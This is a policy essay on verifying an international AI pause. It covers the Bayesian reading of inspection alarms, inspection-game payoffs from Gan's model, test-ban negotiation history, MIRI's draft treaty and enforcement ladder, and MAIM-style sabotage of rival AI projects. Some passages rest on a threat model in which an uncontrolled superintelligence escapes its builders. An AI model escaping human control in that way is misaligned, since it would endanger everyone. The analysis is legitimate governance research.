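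*M* can even be negative. Gan also runs the game with the catastrophe risks from the paper's own takeoff scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% risk of catastrophe. A country that discovers a breakout would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so no amount of evidence justifies racing in response. The rival can work this out, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. In this version, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of pause, when safety research has made a race more survivable.

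### What one alarm proves

The threshold applies to the probability of violation, which can be far lower than the accuracy of the alarm suggests. Suppose a government initially puts the chance of a violation at 5%, and its monitoring system raises an alarm for 90% of violators and 5% of compliers. In 2,000 such cases, the system would flag 90 of the 100 violators and 95 of the 1,900 compliers, so only 90 of the 185 alarms, or 49%, would be real.

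A second, independent alarm would raise the probability of violation to 94%, because the system would flag 81 of the violators twice but only about five of the compliers. The government should therefore wait for a second alarm before acting if its payoffs set the threshold at 79%, but act on the first if they set it at 7%.

But the second alarm has to be independent of the first. In the 1980s dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests, a second seismic reading with the same faulty correction would have repeated the error and made everyone more confident in the wrong estimate.

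The same calculation is quicker in odds. The alarm is 18 times as likely from a violator as from a complier (90% ÷ 5%), so each alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 18. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 18 to 19 after one alarm and reach 324 to 19 after two. O'Neill calls the multiplier the strength of the evidence and stresses that the starting odds also matter. A government that started with an 18% estimate of a violation would pass the 79% threshold on the first alarm. Two groups of officials with different starting estimates can therefore reason correctly from the same intelligence and disagree about whether to accuse.

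If the threshold is just under 7%, a government that already thinks a violation is 7% likely should act even without an alarm. An agreement between such governments would be very fragile unless they could respond in some milder way than racing.

### When a second look is possible

A second check is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. If the second check in the example finds no violation, the probability of violation falls from 49% to about 9%. At that probability, a government with a 79% threshold would not act, but one with a 7% threshold still would, so the latter gains nothing by waiting.

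The check also has to fit inside the response window. Suppose the first alarm comes three months after a violation starts, a second check takes two more months, and a response takes another two to work. A government that waits for the second check stops the violator after seven months, instead of the five it would take if it acted on the first alarm.

| Start of the breakout in Gan's model | Breakout time | Act on the first alarm (5 months) | Wait for the second (7 months) |
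|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the pause | 12 months | In time | In time |
| Month 12 | 8.61 months | In time | In time |
| Month 24 | 5.74 months | In time | Too late |

In the last row, the government must act on a 49% probability or not act at all. With a 79% threshold, it would not act, which would be the right choice given its payoffs. Breakout time does not change the threshold, but a short breakout time leaves no time to gather the evidence that would raise the probability above it.

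### Deterring a violation

So far we have assumed that a violation has either happened or not. Monitoring can also affect whether one happens, and deterring a violator takes much less monitoring than reliably catching one.

In Gan's game, a country that complies gets 2.5. If it secretly advances, it gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts the race. These prospects are equally attractive when the chance of timely detection is

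(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 32%.

Compliance is the better bet if monitoring has more than a 32% chance of catching a breakout. But Gan points out that a breakout attempted at the 32% level would still succeed 68% of the time, so the agreement's safety depends on deterring attempts.

Whether that is good enough depends on the rival. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, distinguishes partners who would comply anyway, partners who would violate regardless of monitoring, and partners whom good monitoring can deter. If the inspecting country probably faces a deterrable partner, it should make its alarm just sensitive enough to deter violations, because more sensitivity would only add false alarms. If deterrence is unlikely to matter, it should set the alarm according to how likely it thinks a violation is, much as in the example with the 5% starting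 probability.

Weissenberger finds that verification may not be worth having when the partner would very probably comply anyway. Suppose a system strict enough to deter violations would falsely accuse a complying partner 10% of the time, and each false accusation would destroy half the treaty's value. False accusations would then destroy 5% of that value on average. Suppose also that an unanswered violation would destroy all of the value, and that verification would deter every partner that would otherwise cheat. Verification would then be worth having only if the chance of facing such a partner exceeded 5%.

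Deterrence also requires the inspecting country to carry out its threat to act on alarms. Once the threat has made a partner comply, every alarm is false, so the inspecting country would do best to ignore them all. If the partner expects that, it no longer has a reason to comply. Game theorists usually solve this with "inspector leadership", in which the inspector announces a rule for raising the alarm and commits to following it.

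The 79% threshold causes a similar problem. A government that does not act on a 49% suspicion may be making the best choice once the alarm has sounded, but a violator who knows this can ignore the risk of a single alarm. The probability that justifies a response after an alarm can therefore be too high a threshold to deter violations.

### How false alarms weaken deterrence

Gan assumes that every finding is true, and lists false findings among the omissions that could make cooperation harder. They are easy to add. If a complying country faces a probability *f* of a false alarm that restarts the race, it can expect 2.5 − 1.5*f* instead of 2.5. Compliance now pays less, so the rival must be more likely to catch a violator in time:

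**chance of timely detection ≥ (0.7 + 1.5f) ÷ 2.2.**

This is an extension of Gan's game, though Weissenberger's general condition for deterrence gives the same expression when Gan's payoffs go into it.

| Chance of a false alarm | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 66% |

A country that expects to be accused whatever it does has little reason to comply. So making the alarm more sensitive can eventually weaken deterrence, even though it catches more violators. With these payoffs, each extra percentage point of false alarms has to raise detection by at least 0.68 points.

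In the earlier nuclear accounting example, lowering the alarm threshold from 0.78 to 0.55 of a significant quantity raises false alarms from 1% to 5% and detection from 75% to 91%, which is a good trade. Lowering it again to 0.33 raises false alarms to 16% but detection only to 98%, and under Gan's payoffs deterrence would be slightly weaker than before.

These are chances for a single round of decisions. Over many years of monitoring, even a low rate of false alarms adds up.

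### What the two countries would pay

In Gan's game, findings about a violation arrive at random, averaging *m* a month. The violator has a window of *w* months, so the chance of at least one finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). To bring this to 32%, *m* has to be 0.383 ÷ *w*, so halving the window doubles the rate needed. With a 12-month window, the rate is about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

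Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperation gives a country 1.5 more than a race does, so it will refuse any agreement with *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The monitoring needed for deterrence reaches this ceiling when the follower's shrinking window falls to 6.89 months, at month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, the countries could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

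The date is very sensitive to the price of monitoring and to how quickly the leader can restart.

| Cost per unit of monitoring | Last supportable date if restarting is immediate | If restarting takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | Month 31.8 | Month 25.4 |
| 27 (baseline) | Month 18.9 | Month 10.9 |
| 54 | Never supportable | Never supportable |

Gan chose the price of 27 for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real pause could last. The more useful result is that a pause can become unsustainable while the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. Making cooperation more valuable can postpone this. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same verified safety research, the baseline date moves to month 25.5.

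An agreement is harder to sustain between rivals with equal capability and compute. If simply passing the other's frontier were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout, because the violator would be ahead at once. If a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement would last until month 12.4, but if it took six months, the agreement could never start.

The price ceiling also limits how much safety monitoring can provide beyond deterrence. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring either country would pay for gives a 49% chance of detecting a breakout in time, so an attempt would still succeed about half the time. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times the monitoring needed for deterrence, which would cost far more than the ceiling.

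Gan's equations also give the extra monitoring needed when a government waits for more evidence, although the paper does not calculate it. If a government requires two independent findings before it restarts, it needs about three times as much monitoring, or 0.096 findings a month at the start of the pause, to keep its chance of responding in time at 32%. This exceeds the ceiling of 0.056, so the agreement could not begin.

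Tolerating false alarms also has a downside. A 10% chance that one will end the agreement reduces the expected gain from cooperation by a tenth, which also reduces each country's monitoring budget. This effect alone would bring the last supportable date forward from month 18.9 to about month 16.

### Inspection games

Gan's model is an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes these games as models of an inspector who checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation, such as a treaty, that they may have an interest in breaking. The field grew out of arms control work in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and environmental monitoring, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

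An inspector's test for treaty violations has the same two error rates as any statistical test, false alarms and missed violations. Unlike a disease that doctors test for, a treaty partner can take the test into account when choosing whether and how to cheat, so the inspector has to choose the error rates and predict the partner's behaviour together.

*Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) notes that if timing does not affect how the players value the outcomes, the two overall error probabilities are enough to choose the best test. But timing matters in a breakout. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, Rothenstein and Zamir make the inspector's loss proportional to the time between violation and detection, and they allow each inspection to produce either kind of error. A breakout is a more extreme case, because a delay may cause little loss until the response window closes and nearly total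 loss after that.

In an example from O'Neill's model, a better verification system leaves the inspector less certain after an alarm because of how the inspected party reacts to the system. Officials in the Reagan administration wanted verification systems that would give unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance.

| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it flags a violator | 30% | 76% |
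| Chance that it flags a complier | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the other party cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that a flagged party has cheated | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that an unflagged party has cheated | 50% | 3% |

The improved system makes fewer errors of both kinds and deters most cheating. Because violators are now rare, a larger share of the alarms are false, and any given alarm is about as likely to be false as real. The inspector is still better off overall, but deterrence complicates the earlier calculation, because the 5% starting probability depends partly on how good the other party thinks the monitoring is. A government that improves its monitoring should also expect a larger share of its alarms to be hard to judge.

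O'Neill also objects to rating a verification system only by its chance of detecting a violation. In 1979, American intelligence agencies used "high confidence" to mean a 90% or greater chance of detection. An inspector could reach 100% by accusing the other side every time, but no treaty would survive constant accusations.

### Three inspections or seven

None of these models can determine how large *F* and *M* are, or what chance of a missed violation a government should accept. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on that question when they negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two governments argued over how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on site each year.

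In August 1960 Moscow proposed three inspections in reply to an American suggestion of 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven, while Moscow would accept only two or three. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the American government considered seven inspections necessary because the Soviet Union might otherwise be able to conceal underground tests below five kilotons. In the article's view, advances in seismology had made this demand look unwarranted.

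An invented example shows how much the choice between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose seismologists could not explain 30 tremors a year, three of those were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 56% chance. Seismologists could raise these chances by identifying more of the tremors as earthquakes, but they could not say whether 28% was enough.

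The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even the American government disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed. Khrushchev said that more than three would be spying. Krass found a deeper difference behind this, since American officials considered promises to disarm empty without adequate control, while Soviet officials saw inspection without disarmament as espionage. Each extra inspection therefore reduced the American risk of missing a test, but harmed the Soviet Union even when inspectors found nothing.

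The negotiators also misunderstood each other. Soviet officials left informal talks in 1962 believing that the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections. Dean, who had spoken without an interpreter, insisted he had said eight to ten. In April 1963 the United States and Britain tried a compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

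On 15 July the American envoy Averell Harriman reported that Khrushchev had withdrawn even his offer of two or three on-site inspections, according to a telegram in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, but it also let both sides keep testing underground.

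Daley uses the episode to argue that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. He draws on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of verification politics, who argues that the ability to monitor does not alone determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Instruments' detection limits and measurable false-alarm rates rule out some positions, and politicians choose among the rest by deciding how much risk to tolerate.

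Even real uncertainty can be useful to someone who wants no agreement. For example, a state could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban made generous assumptions about how easy this would be and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters emphasised how hard the cavity would be to build and the consequences of getting caught. Gallagher, in *The Politics of Verification*, follows such disputes from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that American assumptions about verification repeatedly hindered stable agreement. An article with the same title, *The politics of verification* (1993), goes further and accuses opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainty. It blames the lack of further limits on testing mainly on the unwillingness of several administrations, not on inadequate verification.

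Daley expects the same contest over limits on AI training. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Some objections to the agreement would expose real defects, and others would be attempts to defeat it. Daley also thinks the dispute could escalate. A country that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain of compliance. Critics in the rival's capital can then demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

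## The view that a missed violation is the worse error

In the test-ban talks, too few inspections might have let the Soviet Union set off some small underground explosions undetected. Some people who want to restrict AI think missing a violation of an AI agreement could lead to human extinction. If they are right, governments should put up with many false alarms to avoid a single miss.

### Why one miss could be final

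The first argument for this view is that AI could advance very quickly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, all working around the clock. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. An inspector who spent a month confirming a suspicion would give the violator the equivalent of ten months of ordinary progress. The tenfold figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, but any large speed-up leaves little time between the first sign of a violation and its completion.

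Governments also could not undo the result of a missed violation. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most people still think was worth having because it kept the number of nuclear states down. MIRI's researchers make this comparison in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and argue that a ban on superintelligence must not fail even once. Hendrycks and his co-authors likewise think there may be only one chance to keep control of AI that improves itself, because people who lose control cannot go back to a safer version.

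Finally, MIRI's researchers think that, unlike with most weapons, an incompetent violator building superintelligence would be no less dangerous than a competent one, because nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal. Automated training, rather than a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine an AI's behaviour, and nobody can say with certainty how it will act in a new situation. A careless country or company that built superintelligence would therefore probably lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, including the builder. If the builder somehow kept control, it could dominate its rivals. A rival government has reason to fear both outcomes, even if the violator is neither malicious nor competent.

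MIRI's researchers think extinction is the likely result, but they argue that a 10% chance would be enough to justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey is decent evidence that the worry is widespread, but much weaker evidence of how much harm one missed violation would do, since a secret project could fail, stall or stop well short of superintelligence.

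### What the MIRI draft forbids

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would bar its members from building superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To leave a margin for error, it also restricts activities that fall well short of building such an AI.

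| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations | Forbidden |
| Further training, above 10²³ operations, of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Holding a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |
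| Research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, make it much cheaper to train or help developers evade monitoring | Monitored or forbidden, depending on the topic |

The draft's training limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times as much computation as the draft would allow.

The limit on clusters is meant to make the limit on training hard to evade. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The time falls in proportion to the number of chips, so a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would cross the training limit in about 12 days. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips but are unsure about 1,000, so a violator could cross the limit before anyone noticed the site. The violator would still be some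 way from superintelligence, because MIRI deliberately set the limit below the level at which it expects models to become dangerous.

If governments scrapped existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI's draft instead lets the chips keep running, because its authors think that inspectors can monitor them and that people would lose a lot without them. So even people who consider a missed violation potentially fatal will accept a shorter breakout time if lengthening it would mean giving up too much.

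### Verification for secret projects, enforcement for open ones

The draft relies on chip inventories, inspections, national intelligence agencies and interviews with AI researchers to find secret projects. It also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since someone working on a secret project may be frightened by it too. These measures don't stop a country that breaks the rules openly or never joined, so the draft relies on export controls for those cases and, if they fail, on enforcement. Enforcement also applies to secret projects once they are found.

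Enforcement gets harsher in steps, each with its own standard of evidence. An Executive Council makes most decisions, and at first its only members are the United States and China.

| Step | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Asking another party to explain itself | A concern, which may be about an ambiguous situation | Any party; the other must reply within five days |
| Inspecting a suspected site, with access within 24 hours | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | The Council, by consensus |
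| Extra monitoring, surrender of chips or a call for sanctions | A finding that a party broke the agreement | The Council, by consensus |
| Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes | "Credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to | Any party, with a Council review afterwards |

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the last step as "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" for when other methods fail. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker must publicly state its targets and when it will stop, and may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government.

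Strangely, the most violent step on this ladder needs the fewest people to agree. Either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centres, but neither could veto an attack on them. A government might therefore find it legally easier to sabotage a site than to inspect it. MIRI's researchers hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade countries to wait for a ruling before they attack. But a deadline does not help much if the accused country sits on the Council and refuses its consent. The later review has the same weakness, because an attacker on the Council could presumably block a finding against itself.

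The draft's list of definitions omits both "credible information" and "credible evidence", and the enforcement articles don't specify a probability for either. In the earlier example, one alarm left a government 49% sure of a violation. Officials could honestly disagree about whether that is credible evidence.

Another clause makes a violation easier to prove. If someone develops AI without authorisation and exceeds the training limits, the coalition assumes that the aim was superintelligence. An accuser only has to show that the training took place. The violator can't escape by claiming it was building a medical model, since the coalition can authorise large medical models in advance. This seems sensible, because intentions are hard to prove and, on MIRI's view, an accidental superintelligence is as bad as a deliberate one. But a company that miscounted its computation would be in the same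 legal category as a state racing for superintelligence.

Members also promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows the rules. If they kept that promise, false alarms would do much less harm. But I doubt any treaty designer would want to depend on it, because a nuclear-armed country is unlikely to stay calm after a rival mistakenly bombs its data centres.

### Sabotage without a treaty

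Hendrycks and his co-authors also think rivals should be ready to attack a dangerous AI project, but they doubt that a treaty would come first, because armed forces want many of the capabilities that a moratorium would ban and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. That expectation should deter states from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the great powers are already close to this situation, whether or not they realize it.

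MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack would have brought devastating retaliation. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. MAIM therefore works only if a state can spot the project and disable it within the response window.

The proposed attacks also escalate in stages. States would start by spying on developers, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack data centres and power plants with cyberweapons, and after that with missiles. Finally, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

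They set a lower standard of evidence than MIRI does. A state should expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", even if that belief is wrong.

The scheme depends on several assumptions. Spying has to be fairly easy, and the paper claims that one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Data centres have to remain vulnerable. The paper argues that they will, because building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each side must also understand how far the other would go, or it might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Finally, terrorists and reckless regimes must not get AI chips, because they may not respond to threats in the same way.

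### Whether rivals could see a bid in time

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) objects in detail to the assumption about spying. It accepts the basic logic of MAIM but argues that states would often misjudge each other's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, and order sabotage. Or they might watch the chips closely and miss a new AI model design that mattered more.

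The article's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers said better algorithms had helped them build it cheaply, and it surprised senior American officials. This is good evidence that counting chips can give a misleading picture of a rival's progress. It is weaker evidence that a state could hide a bid for superintelligence, because such a bid might need far more chips than R1 did, and because R1 was not a secret project that spies had been told to find.

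Sudden jumps in progress would make the problem worse, because a laboratory could achieve a breakthrough and use it before foreign intelligence agencies understood what had happened. Agencies would also have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. Their spying could cause a crisis, because a spy measuring a rival's progress takes much the same information as one trying to copy it. Each side also has a reason to hide its progress and spread false information about it.

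AI Frontiers also describes how uncertainty could lead to a first strike. A government that thinks its rival is about to attack may attack before it loses the chance, and the rival can reason in the same way. This could happen even if neither is close to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated some of this. They expect the threat of sabotage to make states more willing to accept inspections, since a country that can prove its data centre only serves customers has less reason to fear an attack. They also suggest that an AI could examine code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, so inspectors would learn no trade secrets. But according to the AI Frontiers article, such a tool does not exist yet and might arrive too late.

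I think the inspection reply works fairly well for known data centres whose owners want to prove their innocence. It does little about a small team working on algorithms in secret, because nobody knows where to look. It also brings MAIM closer to the kind of agreement it was supposed to replace, with inspectors, declared sites and rules about which projects are acceptable.

A defender might add that a state could justify the mildest sabotage on weaker evidence than a missile strike, because ruining a few weeks of training does limited harm to an innocent developer. But the paper points out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. A developer who blames a software bug will fix it and carry on, so the sabotage delays the project without deterring anyone. If the developer realises that a foreign state was responsible, the sabotage may work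 as a deterrent, but it may also create pressure to retaliate.

### When an irreversible loss justifies acting on weak evidence

The more harm a missed violation would do, the less evidence is needed to justify a response. Very weak evidence may be enough when the harm would be an irreversible catastrophe, but only if the response is likely to stop the violation and unlikely to cause another catastrophe.

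Suppose the probability of a violation is *p*, and a real violation would end in catastrophe with probability *q* if nobody stopped it. A response stops it with probability *s*, which removes *p* × *q* × *s* of the risk. But the response also has a probability *r* of causing an equally bad catastrophe, for example by starting a nuclear war. Leaving aside smaller costs, the response reduces the overall risk only if

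**p > r ÷ (q × s).**

The size of the catastrophe does not affect the comparison, because making it a thousand times worse, or infinitely bad, makes both risks worse to the same degree. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that half of all unstopped violations would end in catastrophe.

| Response | Chance it stops the violation | Chance it causes a catastrophe | Probability of violation needed |
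|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly spoiling a training run | 30% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Open cyberattack on a data centre | 50% | 1% | 4% |
| Missile strike on a data centre | 80% | 10% | 25% |
| Missile strike after the violator has copied the model elsewhere | 10% | 10% | Never justified |

On these numbers, fear of extinction supports the first two responses even when the evidence is very weak, but a missile strike needs much stronger evidence. In the last row, the response window has closed, so a strike carries the full risk of war and removes very little of the risk from AI.

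Someone could object that extinction is worse than nuclear war, which many people would survive. If a war were a tenth as bad, the missile strike in the third row would need only a 2.5% probability of violation. A footnote in MIRI's draft calls a single superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, but the draft also says that humanity would probably survive the wars AI might provoke and might not survive an AI that escaped human control. Readers who agree about the evidence could therefore still disagree by a factor of ten about what probability of violation would justify a strike.

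People who think superintelligence would be fatal also have reason to worry about false accusations. A false accusation could destroy the agreement, and the race that followed might produce superintelligence. They should include that possibility in *r*. The more dangerous they think a race would be, the more reason they have to choose a response that preserves the agreement.

### When a country would rather wait

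Restarting its own AI programme can be a bad response for a country even when it is certain of a violation. In the high-risk version of Gan's game, where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a country would rather wait than restart.

With Gan's usual values for survival, control and costs, the value of racing is then 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. A country that waits gives up its share of control but avoids most of the cost. Even if a lone violator is as likely to cause a catastrophe as a race, the value of waiting is 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 = 0. Waiting is therefore the better choice, and its advantage grows if one reckless project is less dangerous than two.

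With these payoffs, racing is never the better response to a violation once a race carries a 70% risk of catastrophe. If a lone violator carries a 20% risk, as in Gan's main example, the threshold falls to about 53%. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone therefore has a strong reason not to respond to a violation by racing to build it.

This also affects whether an agreement can last. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, so at Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the two countries can sustain cooperation only from then until month 10.4.

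A safer technology does not necessarily make the agreement last longer. Gan also considers a scenario in which full-speed development by one country carries a 25% risk and a race carries a 28% risk. The threat to restart is believable from the first day, but cooperation prevents less harm, so the countries are willing to spend less on monitoring. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement lasts until month 0.1. Halving that cost extends it to month 5.3. Like Gan's other dates, these are illustrative.

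In Gan's game, a country that discovers a breakout can restart or wait, but it cannot sabotage the violator or bomb its data centres, which are the responses that MIRI and the MAIM paper rely on. The result is therefore evidence against racing in response, but it doesn't show whether an attack would be wise. The MIRI draft says leaders might have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. If a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, staying in the agreement has the higher expected payoff in Gan's game, even for a leader who is certain that the secret project exists but cannot stop it.

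## The view that a false accusation is the worse error

People who think a false accusation is the worse error start from the point that if a country can do better by staying in an agreement after a real violation, it has even less reason to leave over one that never happened. Rivals keep to an agreement because each expects the other to, so a mistaken finding can start the race that both had agreed to avoid.

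In Gan's simulations of an AI pause, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80% to 27% if both countries pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, and to 2.3% if the pause lasts 36 months. A false alarm that ended a three-year pause after one year would therefore raise the risk from 2.3% to 27%, even though neither country had cheated.

These figures hold only if the first country to complete the takeoff also ends the danger from its rival's AI. If the rival completes its programme too, even a 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk, so a false alarm can destroy much less.

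### How suspicion alone can end cooperation

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of men can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather share the stag than eat anything else. But if one man leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing, so each stays only if he trusts the rest. If a man voices a doubt, even an unfounded one, the others fear that he is about to leave. They become more likely to leave themselves, which gives him more reason to go and can end the hunt.

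States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, a country in an AI pause might install more chips so that it could restart quickly if its rival cheated. Those chips would also let it break out quickly, so its rival would have reason to install more too.

Gan's pause works much like the stag hunt. Even after both countries have accepted the agreement and paid for monitoring, racing remains an equilibrium, because neither gains by holding back if it expects the other to race. Gan's payoffs also imply how much a country can distrust its rival before complying stops being the better choice, though Gan does not calculate this. Suppose each country has a 40% chance of finding a breakout in time. If its rival complies, a country gets 2.5 by complying and 2.32 on average by secretly advancing. If its rival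 is secretly advancing, it gets 0.76 by complying and 1.0 by advancing too. Complying is therefore better only if the country believes the chance that its rival is advancing is below 43%.

| Chance of finding a breakout in time | Suspicion at which compliance stops paying |
|---|---|
| 32% (the least that deters cheating) | Any at all |
| 35% | 21% |
| 40% | 43% |
| Just under 49% (the most either country would pay for at the start) | 64% |

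If monitoring is only the cheapest that deters cheating, a country with the slightest doubt about its rival would do better to race. A false accusation creates doubt on both sides, because the accuser suspects a violation and the accused wonders whether the accuser is about to restart. Better monitoring lets countries tolerate more doubt before racing becomes the better choice. Jervis also thought inspections could ease the dilemma by calming immediate worries and giving warning of later dangers. So this argument supports spending more on inspection, as long as the inspectors are rarely wrong.

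### From a false accusation to a race

Suppose two countries have paused, and country A wrongly concludes that country B is hiding a training run and says so publicly. B knows the charge is false, but not whether A made an honest mistake or wants an excuse to restart. The United States and China would readily suspect each other of wanting an excuse. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

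B denies the charge, but a guilty country would deny it too. A may even treat the protest as proof of guilt. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson discussing the treaty that created NATO at a 1949 Senate hearing. Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Officials who think their own peaceful intentions are obvious see no innocent reason for the other side to be alarmed.

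B then has to prepare in case A leaves the agreement. It might move some chips out of declared data centres, let a small team resume forbidden research or delay the next inspection. Jervis gives an example of how planners can talk themselves into this kind of hedge. In a 1903 memo, British army planners considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. They compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and they recommended building without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

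Once B has hedged, A's accusation has become true. Inspectors return and find that chips are missing, and A takes this as confirmation of its original claim. A restarts its programme openly and B follows. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a similar end to an agreement that relies on verification. If one state failed to comply and prove it, the others would probably stop complying and stop verifying their own conduct, which would put everyone in more danger. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* uses Jervis's term "spiral model" for the general pattern, in which states that want only security still drive each other into competition. By the end, an outsider could hardly tell this history from one in which B had cheated all along.

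But the spiral can stop at any stage. B might decide not to hedge, A might not discover the hedge, or both governments might step back before they race. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three steps toward a race has a 50% chance of happening if the spiral gets that far. A false accusation would then cause a race one time in eight. In Gan's game, the average loss from a false accusation would fall from 1.5 to about 0.19. If accusing a real violator still recovered 0.4, the action threshold would drop from 79% to about 32%. The case against accusing on weak evidence therefore depends heavily on how often accusations escalate. The war that followed mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 shows that the worst outcomes are possible, but we can't estimate how often they happen from one war.

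### Why rare errors become likely over a long pause

A false alarm at any one check could end an agreement. Suppose inspectors check a complying country once a month and wrongly flag it 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 36 months is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

| False alarms per monthly check | At least one in 36 months | At least one in 60 months | At least one in 36 months if inspectors check both countries |
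|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 95% | 98% |
| 1% | 30% | 45% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 6% | 7% |

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a 60-month pause. To limit the chance of any false alarm in 36 months to 5%, inspectors could wrongly flag one complying country only about once in 700 checks.

Real errors would not be fully independent. If a monitoring system flags some unusual but permitted kind of work as a violation, it will probably do so again next month. This gives a country a better chance of avoiding false alarms altogether, but a country that does this kind of work could set one off every month.

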